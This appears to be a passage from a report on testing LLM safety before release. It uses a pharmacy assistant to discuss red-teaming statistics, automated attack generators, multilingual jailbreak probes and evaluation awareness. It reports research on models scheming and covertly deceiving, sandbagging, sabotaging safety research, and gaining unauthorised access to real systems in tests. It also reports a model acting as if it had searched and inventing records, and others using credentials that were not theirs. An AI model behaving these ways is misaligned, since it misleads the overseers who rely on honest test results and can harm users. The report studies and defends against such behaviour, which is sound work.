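Chang's 20.1% measures how often participants succeeded in exposing flaws in ChatGPT with prompts written for that purpose. It is easy to misread as the share of medical answers that ChatGPT got wrong. Participants who tried less hard to expose flaws would have reported a lower figure for the same model.

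The topics in a red team's report also reflect its brief. *STAR* compared its conversations with ones that real users had flagged because a model behaved badly. About 30% of the flagged conversations were grouped under advice and recommendations, compared with about 1% of *STAR*'s and 0.5% of Anthropic's. The users and testers used different models, and people flag conversations for reasons other than danger. Even so, a company that set its priorities by counting red-team findings would have paid little attention to the subject users complained about most.

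Repeating a prompt helps with part of the problem. The rate at which a fault harms customers is roughly

(share of customers in that situation) × (chance that the model fails in it)

and a red team can estimate only the second factor. If the model drops the "Mondays only" note from the fridge chart in three out of ten attempts, and one customer in 5,000 asks for such a chart, a chain with 10,000 questions a day would produce about 0.6 faulty charts a day, or four a week. The chain has to get the one in 5,000 from its logs or its staff. For a new product, there are no logs, and the estimate may be little better than a guess.

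Failures also appear and disappear between runs of the same prompt. When Balazadeh and colleagues reran their 32 prompts two to four months later, many no longer produced the harmful reply, in some cases even on the model where a participant had found it. Of Chang's 376 prompts, 81 got an acceptable answer from GPT-3.5 and an inappropriate one from a newer version. Some of those may be real regressions, but each version answered each prompt only once, so others may be due to chance.

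The chain can also estimate how many kinds of failure remain by running two red teams that don't talk to each other and applying a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. If one team finds 12 kinds of failure, the other finds 10 and they have four in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. Between them the teams have found 18, so about 12 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious faults, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Both teams may also miss the problem with the diabetes tablet if nobody on either team has ever fasted for Ramadan.

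## Whether automated test generators can find the same harms

Participants in the clinical workshop spent nearly three hours on each failure they found, and a program can send a model thousands of prompts in that time. If the program could also find the problem with the queue or the diabetes tablet, the pharmacy chain would have little reason to pay a red team.

### The case for automation

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, compared manual and automated attempts on Crucible, a website where anyone can practise attacking AI systems. Dreadnode, the security company where the researchers work, runs the site. Each of the 30 challenges set a goal, such as getting a language model to reveal a secret string of characters. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 people made 214,271 attempts. People who used a program on a challenge solved it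 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who typed every attempt themselves.

Persistence explains some of that gap. The average automated session had 472.5 attempts, while the average manual one had eight. About 2% of all attempts succeeded. At that rate, eight independent attempts would have about a 15% chance of at least one success, and 472 would almost always produce one. The researchers also identified automated sessions partly by their number of requests, so a person who gave up after three tries counted as a manual failure. Users chose their own method, and those who can write an attack program are probably better attackers anyway.

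Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automated search. Their figures don't really support this, because people who mixed the two methods on a challenge solved it 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who only used programs. (People may have switched methods mainly on the challenges that were giving them trouble.)

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports a smaller experiment in which a generator and human experts had the same number of queries to test one open model. The generator found 47 confirmed weaknesses and the experts found 12. The researchers had fixed six categories of weakness in advance.

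So programs probably search better than people once someone has said what to search for. Crucible's attackers knew their target, and the site could detect a success because it held the secret string. Their task didn't include working out what could go wrong in a setting such as a pharmacy counter.

### Gaikwad's reply

Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, accepts that automation wins these contests and denies that it makes human testers dispensable. The argument runs as follows:

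1. A threat model reflects the languages, laws and institutions of the people who write it.
2. Tests built from a threat model rarely reveal the harms it leaves out.
3. Searching harder inside the threat model doesn't add the missing harms.
4. So finding them takes testers whose setting differs from the developers'.

The argument draws on cryptography and medicine. For about twenty years, academic cryptographers judged a system by its mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson studied how criminals had stolen money through cash machines and found that they had exploited badly built systems and careless procedures, and had hardly ever broken the mathematics. Later attacks, such as working out a secret key from how long a calculation takes, came from researchers with different backgrounds. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials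 from 1977 to 1993, so researchers learned about doses and side effects mainly from men.

Gaikwad also cites the pulse oximeter, a device that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood. Manufacturers calibrated it mostly on people with light skin, and a 2020 study found that it missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. This example fits the argument less well than the others. Researchers had already documented the error in 2005 and nobody fixed it, so more testers would not have solved the problem.

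A program that looks for mathematical weaknesses has no information about how bank clerks behave, but a language model's training data includes plenty of text about Ramadan, diabetes tablets and impatient customers. The generator may therefore already have the knowledge needed to add the missing harm. The two sides disagree about whether it will use that knowledge without being told to.

### Whose list of harms

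The claim that a threat model reflects its authors has the best support. Most public safety datasets are only in English, and testers who reuse a dataset also adopt its idea of harm. One red-teamer in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* built new tests from a dataset with 14 ready-made categories. Another considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published list of risks, but that check can't reveal a category missing from the list.

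The people who run a test also shape it through their instructions, even when a program does the attacking. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers and rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. One attacking model made 100 attacks per version on each of five target models, 22,500 in all.

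Instructions that named a broad kind of harm or one very specific harm led to more successful attacks than instructions in between. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they defined the harm. Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find. That seems right, but the success rates are only indirect evidence, because they measure how well the program carried out its instructions, not what it might have found otherwise.

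### A probe in six languages

Gaikwad ran a small experiment to see whether English tests miss failures in other languages. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was given the same 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. One program translated the requests and another, Llama Guard 3 1B, graded the replies. The experiment took about two hours on a laptop.

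The results leave out 25 requests about copyright, because the model could recite English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent ones in Yoruba. On the other 75, it gave no unsafe replies in English and five to eight in each of the other five languages, or 35 out of 375 in total (9.3%). If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would come up about once in 800 tries (p = 0.0013).

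That calculation treats the 375 results as independent, but they come from the same 75 requests in five translations, and a request that gets through in Hindi may well get through in Bengali. If the same seven requests had failed in all five languages, there would be only seven separate cases in which English came out safer. The probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 2⁷, or about 0.8%, so the difference still looks real.

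The cause of the difference is much less clear. A clumsy translation can hide what a request is about, so the model may answer something it would refuse in good Yoruba. The grader may also make more mistakes in some languages than in others. Six of the seven unsafe Yoruba replies came from a group of only 25 requests, and no Yoruba speaker has checked them. Gaikwad says the figures should be read as a lower bound, because real speakers use slang and local references that machine translation loses. That claim is too strong, because translation and grading errors could also have pushed the figures up.

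A person chose the languages for the probe, and programs did the rest without help from anyone who speaks them. The probe therefore shows a gap in what English tests cover, but not that only people can close it. It also tested for the same harms in every language, so testing in Tagalog would not have revealed a harm missing from HarmBench's list.

### More languages and longer conversations

Gaikwad cites a much larger automated test from *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025). Their method, MM-ART, holds a five-exchange conversation in one of seven languages. A language model writes each message in English after reading the last reply, and a program translates the messages and replies. The researchers report up to 195% more safety failures than in a standard single-message test in English.

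That figure compares Japanese conversations after five messages with single English messages, so it combines two changes. The average attack success rates for four models separate them:

| | After one message | After five messages |
|---|---|---|
| English | 21% | 36% |
| Japanese | 34% | 62% |

Switching to Japanese adds 13 points, continuing in English adds 15, and doing both adds 41, more than the two combined. But Japanese was the worst of the seven languages, and two of the four models didn't officially support it. Spanish, French and German, which share the Latin alphabet with English, were close to English on the first message.

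MM-ART gives Gaikwad strong evidence that English tests overstate safety, but it fits less well with the claim that automation can't find what's missing. After the researchers added six languages, a program found the failures without a red-teamer who spoke any of those languages. The researchers had also chosen the seven categories that the failures belonged to, however, so MM-ART doesn't show that a program can come up with a new category.

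The results of both experiments also depend on the grader. When Singhania and colleagues replaced their usual grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Llama Guard 3, the success rates were four to five times lower. They read some of the replies and found that Llama Guard had missed many unsafe ones. Gaikwad used a smaller version of Llama Guard 3, so some of the 75 English replies it rated safe may have been unsafe. MM-ART got unsafe replies from the same Llama model in 27% of its English conversations, although with different prompts and more messages.

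### Generators that add to the list

A test generator can add topics to the list it starts with, at least under headings that people have supplied. In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) started with eight broad categories, such as privacy and high-stakes professional advice, and used GPT-4 to help divide them into 2,255 narrower topics. A cheaper model then turned these into about 128,000 test questions. The queue could appear under "high-stakes professional advice", but someone would still have to notice that it mattered among two thousand other topics.

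Another approach is to give the generator documents. In *Inverting the Shield*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a system called POLARIS, which they supplied with 16 policies from nine AI companies and the prohibitions in four Chinese regulations. It works in three steps:

1. A language model splits each policy into single rules and writes them in formal logic, so that each test can be traced back to a rule.
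2. The system links the people, things and actions in the rules into a network. A language model adds links the policies never mention, such as that a chemistry laboratory contains ingredients for making other chemicals.
3. The system follows random paths through the network, and a language model turns each path into a realistic question.

A path can join two rules that no single policy puts together. To see how much of this was new, Lu and colleagues measured how close POLARIS's questions were in meaning to those in existing tests. On their loosest setting, POLARIS covered at least 88% of every test in the comparison, and about 35% of its own questions had no close match in HarmBench. Coverage depends heavily on the setting. For SOS-Bench, it fell from 95% on the loosest setting to 9% on the strictest. A question can also be far from HarmBench in meaning and still describe a harm that somebody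 had already thought of, since the prohibitions all came from existing policies.

The pharmacy could try this with its own paperwork. Its dispensing manual tells assistants to read each answer to the end, so nothing in the manual would lead a generator to test for assistants who stop after the first line. The complaints file would be more useful, but only if a customer had complained about the problem. Documents like these could bring a generator much closer to what the counter assistant knows, but they would leave out the queue, which she knew about although no one had written it down.

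Giving the generator a character to play takes even fewer resources. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite up to 150 HarmBench requests from the point of view of invented people. Personas of expert attackers, which the program invented during the run, raised the average attack success rate from 15.3% to 22.3% and made the prompts slightly more varied. Personas of ordinary users raised success only to 16.0% but produced the most varied prompts.

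These personas changed how the generator phrased its requests, but the harmful requests themselves came from HarmBench. The results can also be crude. One persona, a stay-at-home mother, asked how to argue for keeping a gun at home despite legal restrictions. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that personas fall far short of real experience and can be stereotyped. For example, a pharmacy persona called "Muslim customer with diabetes" might mention Ramadan in every message, when a real customer might ask only whether to take the tablet with breakfast.

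Human testers also have blind spots, some of which come from politeness. When 11 professional testers wrote their own personas, all 11 were surprised by prompts the program produced from those personas. Some also found it hard to ask for anything really harmful while writing as themselves. One said, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back."

Generators also stay close to the examples people give them. MM-ART's better generator received five human prompts at a time. The prompts it wrote succeeded slightly more often than the human ones after five messages, but they were less varied, and Singhania and colleagues acknowledge that they remain tied to the human examples.

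Together, these systems strongly suggest that automation can add missing harms, though the additions so far have mostly developed from categories, policies or requests that people supplied.

### Waiting for incident reports

Developers could also release the model, collect reports of harm and add whatever turns up to the threat model. Gaikwad takes this objection seriously and suggests it may already have helped. In 2023, other researchers got GPT-4 to answer 79% of harmful requests by translating them into less common languages, far more than the 9.3% in the new probe. (The two tests used different models and methods, so most of that difference may have nothing to do with incident reports.)

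Some people's harms are reported less often than others'. Public databases of AI incidents draw mainly on news in English, so they record fewer harms to people whom English-language newspapers rarely cover. Fixing reported faults faster won't help people whose harms go unreported. For example, a man whose blood sugar falls during Ramadan may blame the fast and never mention the app to the pharmacy.

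This is a real weakness, but it comes from how organisations collect reports. The chain could take complaints at the counter in Yoruba, or ask a sample of customers a week later how they got on. The bigger drawback is that somebody has to be harmed first, which may be tolerable for a badly worded chart but not for a weekly medicine that kills when taken daily.

### Real people and simulated ones

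Gaikwad's argument concerns harms missing from a list, but some harms are hard to list at all because they arise from what ordinary people do in a conversation. Nature Asia (2026) reports on a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues in which about 1,300 people used language models to make medical decisions. The study was released as a preprint in 2025 and later published in *Nature Medicine*. The researchers concluded that pairing the models with people created problems that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated conversations had predicted.

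The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that people often gave the model incomplete or wrong information, and that the model sometimes gave misleading information back. A model tested on its own doesn't have to deal with incomplete or wrong information, because the test question contains the facts of the case. A simulated patient can leave things out, but they may not be the same things a worried person would leave out.

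Research on customer service supports the same conclusion. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 real people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks. The simulated users cooperated too readily and all wrote in much the same style. They rarely showed frustration or said anything ambiguous, and AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison on shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and their results were less one-sided. Simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks but worse than it was on hard ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American English. They also exposed different failures than real users did, which is perhaps the most direct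 evidence on whether the two kinds of test find the same failures.

None of the customer service tasks was about medical safety, but the pharmacy should worry about an overly cooperative simulated customer. If nobody thinks that a customer might mentally halve the dose because the tablets look large, the simulation won't include it.

These studies support testing with real users more than hiring a red team. About 1,300 people exposed the problems in the medical study by trying to get advice, though nobody had asked them to find faults. Three clever testers might have described every symptom in full and missed those problems, as the simulated patients did. The studies also used only the simulators available at the time, and one built from transcripts of confused customers might do much better.

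### Results that would change the answer

Gaikwad names three findings that would count against the argument: (1) that a program confined to an English-centred list finds local harms as often as local testers do, (2) that the harms English tests miss are spread evenly across languages and countries, or (3) that incident reports bring in harms from non-English speakers as quickly as from English speakers. The probe bears on the second, and its result fits the argument, but it covered only six languages and one model.

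The first finding matters most for the pharmacy's choice, but restricting the generator to the list gives the human testers an unfair advantage. A fair test would let the generator add categories and read the same manuals and complaints as the human testers. If it then found the harms that local testers found, at similar cost, Gaikwad's third step would fail. The case for relying on automation alone would fail if people who know the setting kept finding serious kinds of harm that the generator missed, even after it was given a larger budget and a better underlying model.

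The chain could run a small version of this. It would give its three testers and a generator the same model, documents and budget, and no list of harms. Pharmacists would then confirm each failure and sort it by kind, without knowing who or what found it. Suppose the testers find 12 kinds of failure and the generator finds 30, including nine of the testers' 12. The decision then depends on the three kinds the generator missed. The chain could reasonably do without the testers next time if those three are a rude tone, a broken link and an awkward Polish translation, but not if one is the label with the wrong dose for a child.

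Researchers would need to repeat the test in several settings, because a result from one pharmacy wouldn't show whether generators can find the same harms in hospitals or banks. They would also have to make sure that whoever writes the generator's instructions hasn't read an earlier red team's report. If the instructions mentioned queues, for example, the generator would find many problems with queues, but that would show only that it can search for a harm somebody else has already identified.

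## When a model recognises an unseen test as a test

A held-out question gives a fair result only if the model answers it as it would answer a real customer. Even if the model has never seen the pharmacy's simulated customer with the sore knee, it might infer from her tidy sentences that she is invented, and answer her more carefully than it would a real customer.

Researchers call this evaluation awareness: a model's recognition that it is in a test. Two other problems can produce the same flattering score, and new secret questions deal with them better:

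| What happened | What the model responds to | Do new secret questions expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| It memorised the items | The wording of particular questions | Yes |
| It learned the style of tests | Features that many test questions share, such as an openly harmful request | Only if the new questions have a different style |
| It recognises tests | Signs that the situation is artificial, and perhaps a guess at what the testers want | Not if the new questions also look like a test |

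The first two come from training on test items or similar items. A model needs only a general idea of what tests look like to recognise one.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Across six groups of tests, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Two of the six groups were private OpenAI suites, and these were no harder to recognise. The model usually recognised tests by their format, such as an exam-style question.

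Identifying a test when asked is different from thinking about tests unprompted. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a mention of an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in 26.8% of one group of such tests, 1.2% of another, and none of the capability tests. A model may also distinguish tests from ordinary prompts without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could separate the two using the internal states of each of six models, though the lowest accuracy it reports is modest.

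### What the anti-scheming results can support

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, shows the difficulty most clearly. OpenAI summarises it in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). Scheming here means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. The researchers measured it through covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task.

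They trained versions of two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and tell the model to report violations and to refuse openly if it can't comply. The researchers then ran 26 evaluations, with more than 180 test environments, that they had kept out of training. Different researchers had built these, using different methods and for different uses, so the separation was much stronger than a random split of one pool. (The two organisations shared the training and test data with each other, so the tests were unseen by the models but not by everyone who shaped them.)

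Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also reasoned more often about being in a test, which weakens what would normally be excellent evidence that the training had generalised. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning and rarer when they inserted them.

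A pharmacy example shows how much this can matter. Let s be the share of test questions on which the model suspects a test, f₁ its failure rate when it does, and f₀ its failure rate when it doesn't:

measured failure rate = s × f₁ + (1 − s) × f₀

If a model fails 1% of the time when it suspects a test (f₁) and 5% of the time when it doesn't (f₀), and training raises the share of test cases in which it suspects a test (s) from 20% to 80%, the measured failure rate falls from 4.2% to 1.8%, even though the model handles neither situation any better than before. If it suspects a test in only 5% of its interactions with real customers, it fails in 4.8% of those interactions.

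Editing the models' reasoning showed that awareness of being tested affected the anti-scheming results, but not how much of the thirtyfold drop it explains. In a separate test based on conversations typical of real ChatGPT use, the training cut deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two results aren't directly comparable because it measured them differently, and says it doesn't fully understand why the second reduction was smaller. The training probably made the models less deceptive, but the results don't justify expecting a thirtyfold improvement in real use.

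### Awareness that nobody trained for

This awareness can also arise without safety training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined part of o3's original training, in which reinforcement learning improved the model's capabilities before any safety training. During that run, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. This run was separate from the anti-scheming training, so the rise doesn't measure that training's effect.

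The model reasoned more about graders and oversight even in a test where its reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the change. Other models may have become aware of tests for other reasons. A speaker in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness came mostly from alignment training, and so may take a different form.

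Later training can make the written reasoning harder to interpret. One of OpenAI's tests gives the model a reason to falsify a log. Between the end of the capability run and the released o3, misaligned actions on this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the test. OpenAI says it is still working on ways to tell these two explanations apart.

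### When recognising a test lowers the score

Awareness of a test may also make a model behave worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for measuring awareness, points out that a model might behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The model would then look more dangerous than it is, provided the simulation is sealed off. Simulations aren't always sealed off. Anthropic has described four incidents, found by scanning transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

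A model can also notice the test but misjudge its purpose. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which two OpenAI researchers examined whether six models respected warnings. They compared a safety test with roughly similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Yet all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

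The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, which would make the warning itself suspect. They may have guessed wrong more often on harder cases, so the gap doesn't prove that wrong guesses caused the failures. The test was still somewhat useful because, according to OpenAI, models that did better on it also tended to do better in real use.

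The pharmacy chain could meet the same problem. If a model thinks a question about a sedative's maximum dose is a self-harm test, it may refuse to answer, but if it thinks the question is testing for over-refusal, it may give the number too readily. The chain therefore can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a few points from every score, because it may not know whether awareness raised or lowered the scores.

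### Making the test harder to recognise

Developers have known for some time that they need more realistic tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Sonnet 4.5 produced the remark "I think you're testing me" during testing, and that similar remarks appeared in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic still considered the model safe but called for more realistic scenarios.

Its Risk Report of August 2026 is more cautious about how well anyone can measure the problem. According to Kumari, the report says models may recognise tests more consistently, and understand how people monitor them better, than researchers believe. It also raises the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A model might sandbag a dangerous-capability test on a person's instructions or of its own accord, so awareness of being tested can undermine capability results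 as well as alignment results.

Anthropic has responded by building scenarios from real internal transcripts and running them on realistic infrastructure. It also plans to keep gathering evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as evidence from monitoring after release. That seems wise, because Anthropic admits that its measures of test awareness are imperfect, so it can't use them to prove that a scenario is realistic enough.

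UK AISI has published a more detailed way to check realism. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, where the models had chances to sabotage safety research. Another model played the users and wrote the results of the assistant's tools. To make the simulation convincing, the researchers copied the tools and working pattern of Claude Code, a real coding assistant.

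They then separated signs of a test in the environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool, from signs in the task itself. They summarised the tasks from their colleagues' real Claude Code sessions and ran those tasks again in the simulation. When asked which of two transcripts was more likely to be a test, the models did little better than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models still rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than the real sessions, probably because of the tasks in those scenarios.

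Souly and colleagues accept that this may be unavoidable, because companies don't yet give models many jobs with such high stakes. They add that a model's behaviour in a test is still a reasonable guide if a real task would arouse the same suspicion. The pharmacy should therefore compare how often the model suspects a test in the simulation with how often it does so with customers, and worry about any difference between the two rates.

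The researchers also counted how often a model mentioned testing unprompted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it reasoned before answering, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. These figures depend on the counting rule, because the program running the test can rewind a conversation when the model becomes suspicious and try another approach. Counting only the final attempt would miss earlier suspicion, so the researchers also recorded whether it appeared in any attempt.

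UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that none of the four newer Claude models sabotaged research unprompted in a later round of 297 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of real work, 0 out of 297 would suggest a true sabotage rate below about 1%. But all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, and UK AISI says it can't rule out that this changed their behaviour.

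UK AISI also gave the models transcripts in which an attempt at sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the attempt 7% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. This test showed a difference between the models that was not visible in the zero results, but it is less direct evidence about real use, where a model may never be given such a transcript.

OpenAI says that a test environment one generation of models took for real may look artificial to the next, so testers have to repeat these checks for every new model. They also can't rely on keeping only the transcripts in which the model doesn't mention a test. Anthropic chose its main case studies this way in one automated audit and cautioned that the method was far from enough. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of third-party notes on Mythos Preview, says that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite,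 an analysis of the model's internal states found signs that it was considering whether it was being tested.

### Replaying real conversations

Testers can replay real conversations instead of inventing realistic ones. Williams and colleagues took conversations between people and an earlier model, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these replays as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% of real conversations it classified as tests.

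The replays also helped predict how the model would behave after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, they correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven of 13 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. But they underestimated one fault, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the replay system and the real product.

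A replay tests only the next reply, and it gives little information about harms too rare to appear in the sample. The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour aimed to detect those that occur in at least about 0.003% of cases. At the pharmacy's 10,000 questions a day, a deadly mistake just below that rate would happen about twice a week.

Agent sessions are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and services that have since changed. The researchers had a language model simulate the tools' responses. With access to the original session, the matching code, past tool results and read-only services, the simulation fooled another model 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if simulated and real sessions were indistinguishable. Without those resources, the rate was 11.6%. OpenAI still warns that inconsistencies in the simulated responses can reveal a replay.

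If the chain is launching its first app, it has no conversations to replay, but it could start with a small trial in which a pharmacist checks each answer before the customer sees it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new failures that pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access, built tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Trials like these don't have to imitate real use, but the first failures happen in real work.

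### Changing what the model believes

Researchers can also change a model's awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same. The anti-scheming study did this through the model's written reasoning, which may not include everything that affects its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

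The researchers had built the difference into the model themselves, so they knew what it did outside tests and could check that the method worked. With an ordinary model, testers don't know this. If failures rise after the adjustment, the model may have been hiding them, or the adjustment may have damaged something else, such as its general caution. Testers can compare the result with an unrelated adjustment of the same size. If that adjustment raises failures less, it is more likely that the model was hiding them. Testers also need access to the model's internals, which the pharmacy's outside testers probably won't have.

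Studies differ on how much spoken awareness affects behaviour. Knecht and colleagues, cited in the same work, found that it had little effect in reasoning models, whereas removing it changed the results in OpenAI's study. The effect may depend on the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one test saying that the test measured behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. In the post, peralice calls the results very tentative.

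The pharmacy could easily run that comparison by giving the model the same questions with and without a note saying they are a test. If the results differ a lot, the ordinary score may not hold for customers. A small difference wouldn't rule this out, because the note might change little if the model was already treating the questions as a test. If testers can't tell whether it was, they can decline to give a verdict, as one outside evaluator did when a model appeared to recognise its alignment tests.

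## Reading the four kinds of evidence together before a release

### The life of a finding

The man who manages his mother's eleven prescriptions found that the model often drops the "Mondays only" note when it turns her list into a chart for the fridge. The developers need to learn from this fault, and the chain needs separate evidence that the next version no longer has it.

The outside pharmacists therefore first ask what broader problem the fridge chart illustrates. The model seems to lose conditions when it rearranges information, so it might also lose "stop after seven days" from a phone reminder, or "not with grapefruit" from a handover note for a carer. The pharmacists write 20 item families of ten questions each, with a different condition and format in each family. They give ten families, including the fridge chart family, to the developers and seal the other ten.

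The developers train on their ten families and rerun the whole development suite, partly to check that the model hasn't started adding every possible warning to every chart. The testers then run the old and new versions on the sealed families. Suppose failures fall from 30% to 1% on the development families and from 28% to 6% on the sealed ones. Most of the improvement carried over, but the new version still fails six of the 100 sealed questions. If all six involve handover notes, the model still has a serious weakness there.

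If the developers need to know about the handover notes, that family of tests joins the development suite and the pharmacists seal a new one. After the other families have been used in a few release decisions, the pharmacists retire them too, and the developers keep them as regression tests. The man should also try the new version himself. He may notice that the chart now has the note but is too crowded for his mother to read.

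OpenAI similarly turns findings from automated tests into fixed tests. It gives auditor agents a large computing budget to look for misbehaviour, and the agents change the task in response to the model. They have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Staff confirm such findings and use the resulting tests to try out fixes, so OpenAI would need to hold back some variants for later scores to show that a fix works on cases not used to develop it.

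### Four results for one model

Now suppose the chain has to decide whether to release a version of the model with these results:

| Evidence | Result | What the testers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Development suite | 0.4% failures | 8 of 2,000 replies |
| Held-out suite | 2.5% failures | 25 of 1,000 questions, asked once each |
| Adaptive suite | 26% success for the attacker | 26 of 100 harmful goals, with up to 15 attempts at each |
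| Human red team | Two severe workflow failures | No rate |

The held-out failure rate is about six times the development rate. The model may have been tuned too closely to the development questions, or the outside pharmacists may have written harder ones. To find out, the testers can run both suites on another company's model, which nobody has tuned on either. If it fails about equally often on both, the suites are similarly hard and tuning probably explains the gap. If it fails 1% of the development questions and 6% of the held-out ones, difficulty alone could explain it. An early version of the chain's own model would be a worse comparison, since the developers chose some of their questions because it had failed them.

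Different marking could also produce the gap, so the same pharmacists should mark a shuffled sample of replies from both suites. The failure rate also depends on whether evaluators count replies or questions. If the eight failing development replies came from eight different questions, the model failed 2% of the 400 questions at least once. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds this ambiguity in Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic took five replies to each of 328 held-out prompts and reported harmful replies to four prompts, or 1.2% of them. The share of replies that were harmful could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%, depending on how many of the five replies to each of those four prompts were harmful.

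The adaptive result of 26% looks far worse than 2.5%, but persistence could explain the difference, since 15 independent attempts with a 2% chance each would succeed at least once about 26% of the time. The testers should check which attempt succeeded for each goal. If the chance stayed constant, about ten of the 100 goals would first be achieved in the first five attempts and about eight in the last five. If nearly all 26 successes came on the first attempt, the model is weak on particular topics and persistence mattered little. If most came after the tenth, the tester was learning from the refusals, and a longer test would probably find more. A pharmacist should also read the 26 conversations to judge whether a real customer would behave that way.

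The red team found that assistants skip the warning when there is a queue, and that one copied an older child's dose onto a four-year-old's label. The held-out suite may have missed these failures because it doesn't include such situations, or because its grader passes replies that cause them. Someone outside the development team can search the held-out replies for warnings in the last line. If there are 60 and the grader passed them all, the marking rule is unsuitable for use at the counter. Counting those replies as failures would raise the failure rate from 2.5% to 8.5%.

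### Why an average would mislead

The three percentages average 9.6%, and there is no sensible way to include the two workflow failures. The average also depends on arbitrary choices, such as the number of attempts at each goal. With three attempts instead of 15, it could have been about 3% for the same model. In an average, a better development score could offset a wrong dose on a child's label.

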